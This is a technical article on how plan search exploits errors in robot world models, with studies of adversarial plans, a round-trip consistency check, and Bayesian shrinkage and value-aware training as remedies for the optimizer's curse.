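*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tests plans made with publicly released world models, including DINO-WM, which predicts compressed codes of camera images. In the Wall task, a dot has to get from one room to another through a door. For each of 148 problems, the cross-entropy method (CEM) drew 300 plans in each of 30 rounds, and the researchers ran the current mean plan in the simulator after each round.

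The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the cost in the simulator rose after round 11. LeWM, the model from *LeWorldModel*, showed a milder version of the same pattern on two tasks. Its success rate fell from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another task with a door.

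These averages don't show how many solutions the search abandoned. On 122 of the 148 Wall problems, the plan from at least one round succeeded, but the final plan failed on 64 of those 122. Tian and colleagues call this fraction, here 52%, the *adversarial rate*. Measuring it involves running the planner once per problem with its usual settings, carrying out its plan after every round, and counting the problems that some round solves but the final plan fails. They suggest starting with about 50 problems. They could compare the successful plan with the final one on 61 of the 64 lost Wall problems, and in all 61 the model rated the failing plan higher.

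The test picks the successful round in hindsight. A plan that ends near the edge of the goal area may succeed in one round and narrowly miss in the next, so a rate of a few percent doesn't necessarily mean the search is exploiting the model.

The test covered 13 combinations of model, task and search method. The search methods included CEM and MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which also samples plans but averages them with weights that favour low predicted costs. Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The last two columns below give the final plan's success rate without and with the round-trip check, a repair described later.

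| Model and task | Search | Solved problems lost | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
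| LeWM, Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The usual benchmarks would not have revealed this, because they let the robot plan again after carrying out part or all of a plan. The standard protocol for Wall also stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the decline begins. CEM reached 88% on Wall when it could make a second plan.

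### Why simple filters miss these plans

Some of the failing plans on Wall contained movements larger than any in the training data. Clipping every movement to the range of the training data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% and raised the success rate from 39% to 52%. On TwoRoom, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 7% to 1%, but the success rate also fell, from 77% to 70%, because the limit ruled out useful plans too.

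On Cube, clipping left the adversarial rate at 16%. Only 3% of the movements in that task were out of range, so the failing plans mostly combined ordinary movements into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly. A sequence can be extremely rare even when each of its movements is common, as in the earlier example of 20 random movements.

Another remedy is to raise an alarm when a plan looks suspicious. Tian and colleagues tested how well several scores could be used to distinguish failing plans from successful ones, on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly picked failing plan is rated more suspicious than a randomly picked successful one. A perfect alarm has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5.

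| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Best score based on the size of the movements | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three fail because the search keeps plans whose predicted ending looks like the goal, and a picture of the goal looks like ordinary training data. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and for 95% of those on Cube, the predicted ending was as close to the training data as a real image is, even though that ending did not happen.

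### The round-trip check

A predicted future also has to fit the movements that are supposed to produce it, and Tian and colleagues used this requirement to repair the search. They trained a small network on the recordings to infer the movement between two consecutive states. During planning, they applied it to the world model's predicted states and compared the inferred movement with the one in the plan. They call this the *round-trip check* because it goes from movements to predicted states and back to movements.

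The world models in these tests predict only one state for every five movements, so the predicted states don't reveal the individual movements. For example, steps of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 centimetres end in the same place as steps of 4, 1, 0, 3 and 2. The network therefore estimates only the total of each block of five. On TwoRoom, it explained 96% of the variation in these totals, while a network that estimated the individual movements did no better than guessing their average.

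For each candidate plan, the check squares the difference between the planned and the estimated total of each block and averages the result over the blocks. It then adds this mismatch r to the predicted cost:

new cost = predicted cost + λr.

The weight λ keeps the penalty on the same scale as the cost. A successful plan ranks ahead of an adversarial one if λ times the difference in mismatch exceeds the adversarial plan's advantage in predicted cost. The check can therefore work without reliably identifying bad plans, as long as it penalizes them somewhat more than good ones, on average, over thousands of comparisons.

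On Wall, the check raised CEM's success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. It added 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where the researchers timed it, and the world model needed no retraining. Stopping the search at its best round would have given a success rate of 56%, and penalizing plans on which five versions of the model disagreed gave 61%.

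The check raised the success rate of all seven planners with a high adversarial rate, five of them by a statistically significant amount. None of the other six improved significantly, and five did worse with the check, including one whose success rate fell from 67% to 52% on Push-T. It therefore makes sense to measure the adversarial rate before adding the check.

The check can also miss a wrong prediction if it agrees with the planned movements, for instance when a model lets the dot pass through a solid wall at its normal speed. Since the search now minimizes the mismatch as well, it may find plans that pass the check and still fail. This may be why doubling the number of rounds with the check in place lowered success on Wall from 76% to 65%, although success on Cube rose slightly.

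### Wrong labels in the training data

Much of the result on Wall comes from an inconsistency in the released recordings. For each unit of commanded movement, the dot moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on validation data looked normal. It therefore predicted that a movement would change the dot's position by half the real amount, and the search exploited this error by choosing movements that were too large.

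Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model a little further. The adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and success rose from 39% to 82%. On a smaller set of 50 problems, the same extra training gave 84% success with the corrected positions and 42% with the uncorrected ones, so the labels made the difference. The decline on Wall is therefore good evidence that a search can find and exploit a fault that a validation test misses, but weak evidence about how badly a model trained on clean data would do. The researchers did not trace the causes on Cube and Reacher.

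The faulty model also behaved much like the linear example with true slopes and error slopes. In round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two plans appeared in their real costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so most of the predicted difference was error. With the round-trip check, the share was still 80% in round 20.

### When the model is right and the search is too weak

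In the same month, Jia and colleagues showed that not every failed plan is adversarial. They call a failure a *search failure* when the search misses a good plan that the model would have rated highest, and a *scoring failure* when the model rates a bad plan above a good one.

Their *known-solution test* distinguishes search failures from scoring failures. It needs tasks with a known successful plan, such as the recorded movements that produced the goal image. When the planner fails, the test compares the model's predicted cost for the known solution with the lowest predicted cost among the plans the search tried. If the known solution has the lower cost, the failure is in the search; otherwise, it is in the scoring. In one Push-T problem, for example, the known solution had a predicted cost of 0.091, while the best of the 900 recorded CEM plans had 0.33, so the known solution would have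 ranked first if CEM had tried it.

A scoring failure puts a lower limit on the model's error. Suppose the known solution has a real cost of zero and every plan the search tried has a real cost of at least Δ. If the model still rates one of them at least as good as the known solution, its errors on the two plans must differ by at least Δ. Conversely, if the errors are small compared with Δ, the test will nearly always report a search failure. Under the assumption that the errors are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ and independent of the real costs, it does so with probability at least 1 − δ when

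Δ ≥ σ√(8 log(2(n + 1)/δ)),

where n is the number of plans tried. For 9,000 plans and a probability of 95%, Δ has to be about ten times σ. The proof assumes a fixed set of plans, whereas CEM chooses its plans using the model's errors, so this is only a rough guide.

The results split cleanly by environment. RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen, and the two models tested there had learned from recordings of real robots.

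| Environment | World model | Failed plans | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA 2 | 10 | 0 |

The Metaworld results support Tian and colleagues. The earlier comparison of plans within each Metaworld task showed that the cost formula is reliable on real outcomes but not on predictions. When plans from all tasks were pooled, its AUROC was 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predictions, the latter about as low as the alarms on Wall and Cube. On RoboCasa, the figures were 0.89 and 0.55 for one model and 0.97 and 0.38 for the other. In all these cases, the predicted images lacked the information in the real images that was needed to recognize a good outcome.

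On Metaworld, even a small search found overrated plans. When the researchers cut CEM from 300 plans per round to 30, each search made only 450 predictions, but every failure was still a scoring failure. The predictions were also a poor guide for choosing among sensible options. The researchers gave the models 30 recorded movement sequences for each of 168 new tasks, and in 95% of the tasks at least one sequence succeeded. The cost formula picked a successful sequence in 80% of tasks when it used real outcomes, but in only 50% when it used DINO-WM's predictions, hardly better than the 45% achieved by picking at random.

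On Push-T, by contrast, CEM usually failed because it never tried a plan that worked. The researchers ran all 900 recorded plans for each of 64 practice problems in the simulator. CEM had failed on 20 of these problems and had tried a working plan in only three of the 20, so perfect scoring of the existing plans could have fixed just three failures. Giving the model better plans to choose from did help. On a separate set of 96 problems, adding 100 recorded movement sequences to CEM's final candidates raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 78 and JEPA-WM's from 68 to 82, without losing any that CEM had solved. All 30 newly solved problems had been search failures, and none of the 10 scoring failures improved. This fits the low adversarial rates of 0% to 8% that Tian and colleagues found on Push-T.

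The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task. Jia and colleagues kept Push-T unchanged and stored DINO-WM's internal numbers less precisely. Scoring failures made up 22% of its failures on practice problems at full precision, 80% at 6 bits per number, and 100% at 3 bits. Doubling the distance to the goal also made scoring failures more common, from 3 of 20 to 13 of 25. A planner that passes the test on short tasks may therefore fail it on longer ones.

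### Two results for the same task

The two studies seem to disagree about the Wall task. Tian and colleagues found that CEM abandoned about half of the solutions it had found for plans the model overrated. On the same task, Jia and colleagues classed 19 of 25 failures with DINO-WM as search failures, in which the model rated a good plan above the one CEM chose, but CEM had never tried the good plan.

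The same failure can count as adversarial in one test and as a search failure in the other. Suppose the model rates a path through the door best, CEM's final plan second, and a successful plan from round 11 third. CEM replaced the successful plan with one the model rated higher, so it lost a problem it had solved, and the adversarial-rate test counts that. It never tried the path through the door, so the known-solution test counts a search failure. The set-ups also differed. Jia and colleagues used longer plans and fewer elites, and on Wall they compared the known solution only with the plans in CEM's last round, so a plan from an earlier round that the model rated higher could change some of the labels.

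Jia and colleagues warn that more searching is not guaranteed to fix a "search failure". In Tian and colleagues' measurements on Wall, tripling the number of plans per round raised the success rate only from 39% to 45%, a difference that could be due to chance, and doubling the number of rounds lowered it to 28%. Jia and colleagues improved results much more by replacing 100 of the 300 random plans in CEM's first round with recorded movements. With the same model and the same number of predictions, successes rose from 39 to 59 out of 64.

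## Correcting the estimates with a Bayesian prior

A user can correct the scores without changing the search or the model. Smith and Winkler proposed a correction in the 2006 paper that named the optimizer's curse. It lowers high predictions by an amount that depends on how noisy the predictions are and how good the options usually are. If both of these inputs are right, the correction removes the overestimate completely. Errors in them distort the highest predictions most, and those are the ones a search acts on.

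### The procedure and its proof

The *prior* is the probability distribution of true values among the options, before anyone looks at the predictions. The *noise model* describes how far predictions tend to fall from true values. Bayes' rule combines both with the predictions to give a *posterior*, an updated distribution for each option's true value. The user replaces each prediction with the mean of that option's posterior and picks the option with the highest mean.

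Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The posterior mean of option a is then

r(a) = m + k(v̂(a) − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it keeps only the fraction k of a prediction's distance from m.

The proof that the overestimate disappears does not need normal distributions. Let D be the full set of predictions. By definition, r(a) is the average of v(a) given D. The choice c depends only on D, so fixing D fixes c, and the average of v(c) given D is r(c). The forecast r(c) minus the true value v(c) therefore averages zero for every D, and so averages zero overall. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that c is the best choice on average. Any other rule that uses the same predictions picks some option j,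 whose true value averages r(j), and r(j) cannot exceed r(c).

This is compatible with the earlier proof that unbiased estimates disappoint, because the two proofs hold different things fixed. The error of an unbiased estimate averages zero for a given true value, while the error of a posterior mean averages zero for given predictions. Smith and Winkler note that the decision maker knows the predictions but not the true values (quoted in a reader comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*). However, the posterior mean is biased against exceptional options. With m = 0 and k = 1/2, a plan whose true value is 3 gets a posterior mean of only 1.5 on average.

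### A thousand options

Suppose the true values of 1,000 options have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of them averages 3.24 × √2, or 4.6. Since k is 1/2, the true value of that option averages 2.3. The raw prediction is therefore too high by 2.3 on average, and shrinkage removes this bias by halving the prediction.

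A single result still varies around that forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Shrinking every estimate by the same factor leaves the options in the same order, so the choice and the regret do not change. The best of the 1,000 options is worth 3.24 on average, about 0.95 more than the chosen one.

The forecast's accuracy depends on how accurate the assumed prior is. In the next table, the true values always have a standard deviation of 1, and only the standard deviation the user assumes changes.

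| Assumed standard deviation of true values | Share kept, k | Forecast for the chosen option | Average true value | Remaining overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 2.3 | −1.4 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.50 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| No correction | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Only the ratio of σ to τ affects k, so assuming half the real noise has the same effect as assuming a prior twice as wide as it should be. With an assumed prior standard deviation of 2, the remaining overestimate grows from 0.65 for ten options to 1.4 for 1,000 and 2.1 for a million. A mistake in the prior mean is less serious, because it shifts every forecast by 1 − k times the mistake, however many options there are.

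*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises a puzzle about very wide priors. As the assumed prior gets wider, k approaches 1 and the posterior mean approaches the raw prediction, which is known to disappoint. Yet the proof rules out disappointment for any prior. The two results are consistent because the proof applies only if the true values really are as spread out as the prior assumes, and then the curse is small. If true values in the example had a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking option would usually be far ahead of the others, and its raw prediction would be only 0.3 too high on average.

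### When some predictions are noisier than others

If the noise varies between options, so does k, and the correction can change the choice as well as the forecast. In titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), a post on charitable giving, a donor compares well-studied projects with speculative ones. Both kinds have the same average and spread of lives saved, but the estimates for the speculative projects have errors four times as wide. The donor who picks the highest estimate chooses a speculative project 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative projects would save nearly twice as many lives.

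In the post's basic example, the true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives and the errors have a standard deviation of 50, so k is 0.8. If the errors in speculative estimates have a standard deviation of 200, k is 0.2 for those estimates. A speculative estimate then has to be four times as high as a well-studied one to be chosen.

The same correction stops the robot arm from choosing a fast plan. In the earlier example, slow plans were worth 70 points and their predictions had a noise of 2, while fast plans were worth 62 and their predictions had a noise of 8. With 1,000 plans of each kind, the highest prediction was about 88 for a fast plan and 76 for a slow one. We can use the same normal prior for both kinds, with mean 66 and standard deviation 4, which are the mean and spread of all the plans' real values. The correction then keeps 80% of a slow plan's distance from 66 but only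 20% of a fast plan's. The two scores become about 74 for the slow plan and 70 for the fast one, so the arm chooses the slow plan. This rough prior is enough to correct the choice, but the forecast of 74 is still 4 points too high because the real values are not normally distributed.

Often the user does not know which predictions are noisy, and a very high prediction is then a sign of noise. Suppose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the noise has standard deviation 1 in half the predictions and 5 in the other half, and that the user cannot tell which are which.

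| Predicted value | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.22 |

An option rated 2 is a better bet than one rated 5, because a rating of 5 almost certainly comes from the noisy half. In 2012, Denrell and Liu described a similar reversal in a model of success and skill, where the most successful people can be less skilled on average than those just below them. *A normative theory of luck* explains that exceptional success tends to occur in exceptional circumstances, where early success leads to more success and luck can outweigh merit. A planner that shrinks every prediction by the same factor would miss this reversal, because it would still rank the option rated 5 above the one rated 2.

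### Learning the prior from the predictions

With many options, one can estimate the prior from the predictions themselves, an approach known as *empirical Bayes*. In the example with 1,000 options, the predictions have a variance of about 2. Anyone who knows that the noise contributes 1 can infer that the true values contribute the other 1. The James–Stein estimator, the subject of Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, works this way. For predictions z₁ to z_N with noise of standard deviation 1 and a prior mean of zero, it sets

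k = 1 − (N − 2)/(z₁² + … + z_N²).

For 1,000 options this gives 0.50, give or take 0.02, so the forecast for the chosen option is off by only about 0.1. With ten options, the estimate of k is much less reliable.

Tweedie's formula does not even assume that the prior is normal. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, studied it as a remedy for the overestimation of the largest of many estimates, and credits its first report to Robbins in 1956. For normal noise of standard deviation 1, it reads

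posterior mean at z = z + d log p(z)/dz,

where p(z) is the density of all the predictions at z. To derive it, write p(z) as the average of φ(z − v) over the prior, where φ is the normal density. The slope of φ(z − v) with respect to z is (v − z)φ(z − v). The slope of p(z) is therefore p(z) times the posterior average of v − z, and dividing by p(z) gives the formula. The prior has dropped out, and only the density of the predictions remains.

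If p falls steeply at z, predictions just below z are much more common than those just above it. A prediction of z is then more likely to come from an overestimated mediocre option than from an underestimated very good one, so the formula lowers it. In the 1,000-option example, the slope of log p is −z/2, so the formula halves the prediction, as before.

The formula is weakest at the extremes, which is where a search uses it. To correct a prediction of 4.6, one needs the slope of log p at 4.6, but on average only about two of the 1,000 predictions exceed 4. Geneticists have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. They often test a million genetic variants for a link to a disease and report the strongest links. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, explain that empirical Bayes would give the smallest possible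 squared error if one knew p exactly. In practice one has to estimate the tails of p, so other methods can do better on the largest effects. Forde and her colleagues modified empirical Bayes to deal with this. They also proposed a bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias by simulating new data and was highly competitive in their tests. Methods that correct each significant variant without using the others tended to do poorly.

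Efron also discusses *relevance*, the question of which other cases to learn from. For the robot arm, a prior learned from slow and fast plans together differs from one learned from fast plans alone. Pooling gives more data, but the slow plans may not be very informative about the fast ones.

### Whether an outlier is an excellent option or a large error

A user cannot tell from the predictions alone whether a long tail comes from the true values or from the errors. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 and the true values are normal, but the errors follow the power law from the section on tails, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. A user who assumes the errors are normal will estimate each true value as half its prediction.

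| Predicted value | Forecast assuming normal noise | Correct posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The forecast looks fine at 3 but is more than ten times too high at 10. About one in five sets of 1,000 options contains an error above 10. A correct posterior attributes nearly all of a prediction that large to error, while shrinkage by a fixed factor keeps the same share of every prediction.

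Tweedie's formula makes the mistake worse. At a prediction of 10, the slope of log p is about −0.4, so the formula subtracts 0.4 and gives an estimate of 9.6. The true value is actually 0.4, and the remaining 9.6 is error. The formula assumes normal noise, and under that assumption only exceptional options can explain a long tail.

That explanation can be the right one. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, designed a correction for experiments in which Meta shows a change to some users and compares them with the rest. Ordinary shrinkage lowered the estimates for the most successful changes too far. In their method, the assumed prior variance grows with the size of the estimate, so extreme estimates hardly shrink. The researchers compared forecasts for 167 experiments with the results of repeating them on new samples. Ordinary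 shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, and the new method reduced it by 21%.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the 90% intervals for the raw estimates contained the repeated result 92% of the time. Selection had apparently caused little error in these estimates, so they are a mild test of the correction.

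With spreads of 1, the Meta method would also turn a prediction of 10 into 9.6. This is sensible for an online experiment, because its estimate averages over many users and so has nearly normal noise. That reason doesn't apply to a world model, whose error comes from gaps in its training data. Finding out which tail is the long one requires carrying out some of the highly rated actions.

Scoring a plan again with the same world model does not help correct the estimate. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated 50 firms whose performance was skill plus luck, and replaced the worst 10% in every period with new firms. Half of all new firms were highly skilled. When luck followed a very heavy-tailed distribution and each firm kept the luck it started with, the share of skilled firms first rose and then fell back towards 50%. When each firm's luck changed every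 period, the share kept rising, even with the same heavy tail, because one lucky draw was no longer enough for a firm to keep surviving. A fixed world model's error is like permanent luck, because the model makes the same error every time it scores the same plan.

### Errors that all options share

So far the errors have been independent. Suppose the model also overrates all 1,000 options by 2 points. This doesn't change which option is chosen, but the highest prediction now averages 6.6. A user who shrinks that prediction halfway toward the prior mean of 0 will forecast 3.3, which is 1 point too high.

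Empirical Bayes does worse here. It takes the average prediction, 2, as the prior mean and forecasts 2 + 4.6/2 = 4.3, so the whole shared error remains. Adding more options does not help, because the average of a million predictions would also be 2. The error also does not cancel over many decisions if the same model is used for all of them.

Outside knowledge of the prior mean solves this problem if the noise model allows for a shared error. If the user knows that the average option is worth 0, and the average prediction is 2, the difference must be shared error, which the user can subtract. Without such knowledge, the hierarchical methods of Smith and Winkler and of Rogard, Gelman and Lu, which treat the prior's mean as uncertain too, have the same ambiguity. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes Smith and Winkler's version as shrinking each prediction towards a weighted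 average of the assumed prior mean and the mean of the predictions.

### Does the act of choosing need a correction of its own?

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian needs no extra adjustment for having selected the top-ranked option, because the posterior already accounts for the data that led to the choice. This seems suspicious, since if the prior and the noise are known, an option's posterior mean is the same whether it ranked first out of three or out of a million. Daniel Yekutieli and others replied that whether an adjustment is needed depends on how the selection works.

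Mudd and colleagues give a proof for the case where Dawid is right. Suppose a company tests many changes, each with its own true effect v, and launches those whose estimate x falls in some range S. Among launched changes, the joint density of v and x and the density of x are both the original densities divided by P(S), the overall chance of a launch. The posterior density of v given x is the ratio of the two, so P(S) cancels and selection doesn't change the posterior.

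Now suppose the company tests one change many times and analyses only the experiments that reach S. The true effect v is the same throughout, so the density of each reported estimate is the original density divided by P(S | v), the chance of success given v. This factor depends on v, so it does not cancel. For example, if the change has no effect, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and only results above 2 count, then the reported results average 2.4. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, someone who combines ten of them and ignores the selection gets a posterior mean of 2.2. More reports would only move that estimate closer to 2.4.

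Ordinary planning is the first case, since a planner scores many different plans and keeps all the scores. But if a developer trains ten models, has each score the same plan and passes on only the most favourable score, the recipient needs to correct for how that score was chosen. The recipient could instead ask for all ten scores, because this correction is unnecessary once the posterior includes everything that influenced the choice.

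Leaving out relevant data can also cause too much shrinkage. Mudd and colleagues simulated launches that required good results on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, and corrected the revenue estimate using revenue data alone. When the true effects on the two measures were strongly correlated, the good result on clicks was further evidence of a real effect on revenue. Ordinary shrinkage did not use that evidence, so it lowered the revenue estimate too far.

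One can also correct for selection without a prior. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) develop confidence intervals for the value of an option chosen because it looked best. Their method avoids the dispute over priors but still requires knowing the distribution of the noise.

### When nobody has a usable prior

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith disagrees in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019). He had spent two and a half years as an analyst at GiveWell, which recommends charities by their estimated cost-effectiveness. He accepts that the method may be excellent for anyone who can compare plenty of past estimates with measured results, but most decisions about new kinds of projects have no such record.

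Smith calls the Bayesian remedy a *wrong-way reduction*, David Chapman's term, because it replaces a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something people rarely have. For example, he tries to estimate the chance that scientists will emulate a whole human brain in software during his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. A prior built from such numbers looks precise but could be off by a factor of ten or more in either direction. He writes that because ignorance is not a probability distribution, the common fallback of treating all possibilities as equally likely works very well in some situations but terribly in others.

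One reply is that leaving the estimates alone also assumes a prior, an infinitely wide one, which people rarely believe. In the 1,000-option example, any normal prior with the right mean, however wrong its width, gives a better average forecast than the raw prediction, because the best k is 1/2 and every k between 0 and 1 is closer to it than 1 is. But this depends on the noise being large relative to the spread of the true values. If the real standard deviation of the true values is 2, the right k is 0.8, and a user who assumes a standard deviation below about 1.2 would do better with no correction. A rough prior is therefore likely to improve very noisy predictions but may worsen fairly accurate ones.

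In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued that estimates built from rough guesses need a Bayesian adjustment, usually a larger one than people make, but that an explicit formula can rarely provide it. He preferred to compare several ways of looking at a decision and limit the weight given to uncertain ones. Smith thinks this approach is sensible but sees no reason to call it Bayesian.

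In the discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you*, a reader points out that choosing the option with the highest average rating across several models does not limit the influence of an extreme model. If nine models rate an option at 1 and the tenth rates it at 1,000, the average is about 101. Letting each model vote for an option would limit that influence, but the vote count is also an estimate, and the option with the most votes may have received some of them because of errors.

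According to the same post, GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse. It does multiply its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence may not hold up elsewhere. If this were a shrinkage factor with a prior mean of zero, it would imply that the standard deviation of the errors is about 2.6 times that of the true values.

Smith's objection is weaker for a robot that moves cups than for a charity. The robot can build the kind of record he asks for by carrying out hundreds of plans and comparing the results with the predictions. The objection still applies in full to plans that are unlike anything the robot has done, or too expensive or dangerous to try.

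### What shrinkage does to the fast swing

A Bayesian correction barely helps with the ten cup plans if the noise model leaves out the large error on plan 10, the fast swing past the jar. Suppose the user knows that the plans' true values have a mean of 62.5 and a standard deviation of 10.8, and uses these as the prior. Predictions for the other nine plans are typically off by about 2 points. With that noise level, k is 0.97, and the correction lowers the forecast for plan 10 only from 91 to 90, although its true value is 54.

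If the user includes plan 10 when estimating the noise, the standard deviation rises to about 12 and the forecast falls to 75. But this shrinks all ten estimates by the same factor, so plan 10 still comes first. To put plan 8 ahead, the user has to give plan 10 its own noise standard deviation of at least 9.5 points and keep the others near 2, which requires already knowing that the model predicts fast swings badly.

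Even careful Bayesian inference can underestimate a model's error if the model is misspecified. Suppose a robot arm's model assumes that a joint always moves in proportion to its command, while the real joint has a top speed. Ten thousand recordings of slow movements would determine the proportion precisely, and the posterior would show almost no uncertainty about a fast swing. More slow recordings would reduce that uncertainty further without reducing the error.

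Shrinkage can therefore remove the overestimate that comes from noise of a known size and shape, and it can improve the choice when some predictions are known to be noisier than others. Correcting an error like the one on plan 10 requires data about fast swings.

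## Training the model to be accurate where the search will look

Shrinkage barely reduced the error on plan 10, the fast swing past the jar. Retraining might reduce it further, but ordinary training minimizes the average error over all recordings, so it gives almost no weight to a movement this rare. Several methods therefore change what training minimizes, to prioritize accuracy on the predictions that determine which action the search picks.

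### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Developers usually train a world model to maximize the likelihood of the recorded data, which is the probability the model assigns to what happened next. They then use the model to find actions that earn a high reward, although reward played no part in its training. The researchers trained 1,000 models of Cartpole and 2,400 of Half-cheetah, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward earned by planning with it. On recordings of expert behaviour, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more, though with a lot of scatter. On data spread over the whole range of states and actions, the researchers found no clear relation.

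Researchers also tested how much worse planning could get without the model's likelihood score falling. They started with a Cartpole model that let the planner earn a reward of 176, then searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward but keep the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Ordinary training may rarely produce such a model, but if it did, the likelihood score would not reveal the problem.

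One proposed remedy gives each training example a weight that shrinks exponentially with its distance from the best path through the task. This helped when there were few examples, but made results more variable when there were many. The planner did worse with models trained only on examples very close to the best path, because their predictions were unreliable as soon as the cart strayed from it. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance, which is what the planner is supposed to find.

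### Penalizing only the errors that change the value

A *value function* V gives each state a number for how much reward an agent can expect from there on. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call it "an overkill" to fit all the details of what happens next. Their *value-aware* loss for a recorded state and action is

(average of V over the real next states − average of V over the predicted next states)².

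Suppose the value falls by 5 points for each centimetre between the cup and its marked spot, and the table also holds a cloth whose position does not affect the value. One model predicts the cloth's position exactly but puts the cup 1 centimetre too far from the spot. Another predicts the cup's position exactly but misplaces the cloth by 10 centimetres. The ordinary squared error is 1 for the first model and 100 for the second, but the value-aware loss is 25 for the first and 0 for the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the aim as a model that is wrong only in ways that do not matter for the value.

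Nobody knows the value function before training, so the 2017 method takes the worst case over a set of possible value functions. If the set contains only constant functions, the loss is zero for every model, however bad. If it contains every function whose slope is at most C, the loss equals C² times the square of the Wasserstein distance, as *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. That distance is the smallest average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. With such a broad set, the cloth affects the loss again unless the developer also changes the measure of distance between states.

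Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, replaced the worst case with the planner's current estimate of the value function. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Fit the model so that, for each recorded state and action, the average of the current V over its predicted next states is close to V at the recorded next state.
2. Use the model to estimate the value of each action, as its immediate reward plus the discounted average of V over the predicted next states.
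3. Set the new V of each state to the value of its best action.

The second step uses the model only for that average, so a model with zero loss can replace the real environment in the calculation. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) also notes this.

When the average is hard to calculate, Farahmand suggests estimating it from states sampled from the model. With few samples, this can favour a wrong model. Suppose a movement leaves the cup either standing on the spot, worth 100, or lying on its side, worth 0, with equal probability. The correct model has an expected loss of 2,500 with an exact average but 5,000 with a single sample, because the sample varies as much as the real outcome. A model that always predicts a state worth 50 has a loss of 2,500 either way. With 100 samples, the correct model's disadvantage shrinks from 2,500 to 25.

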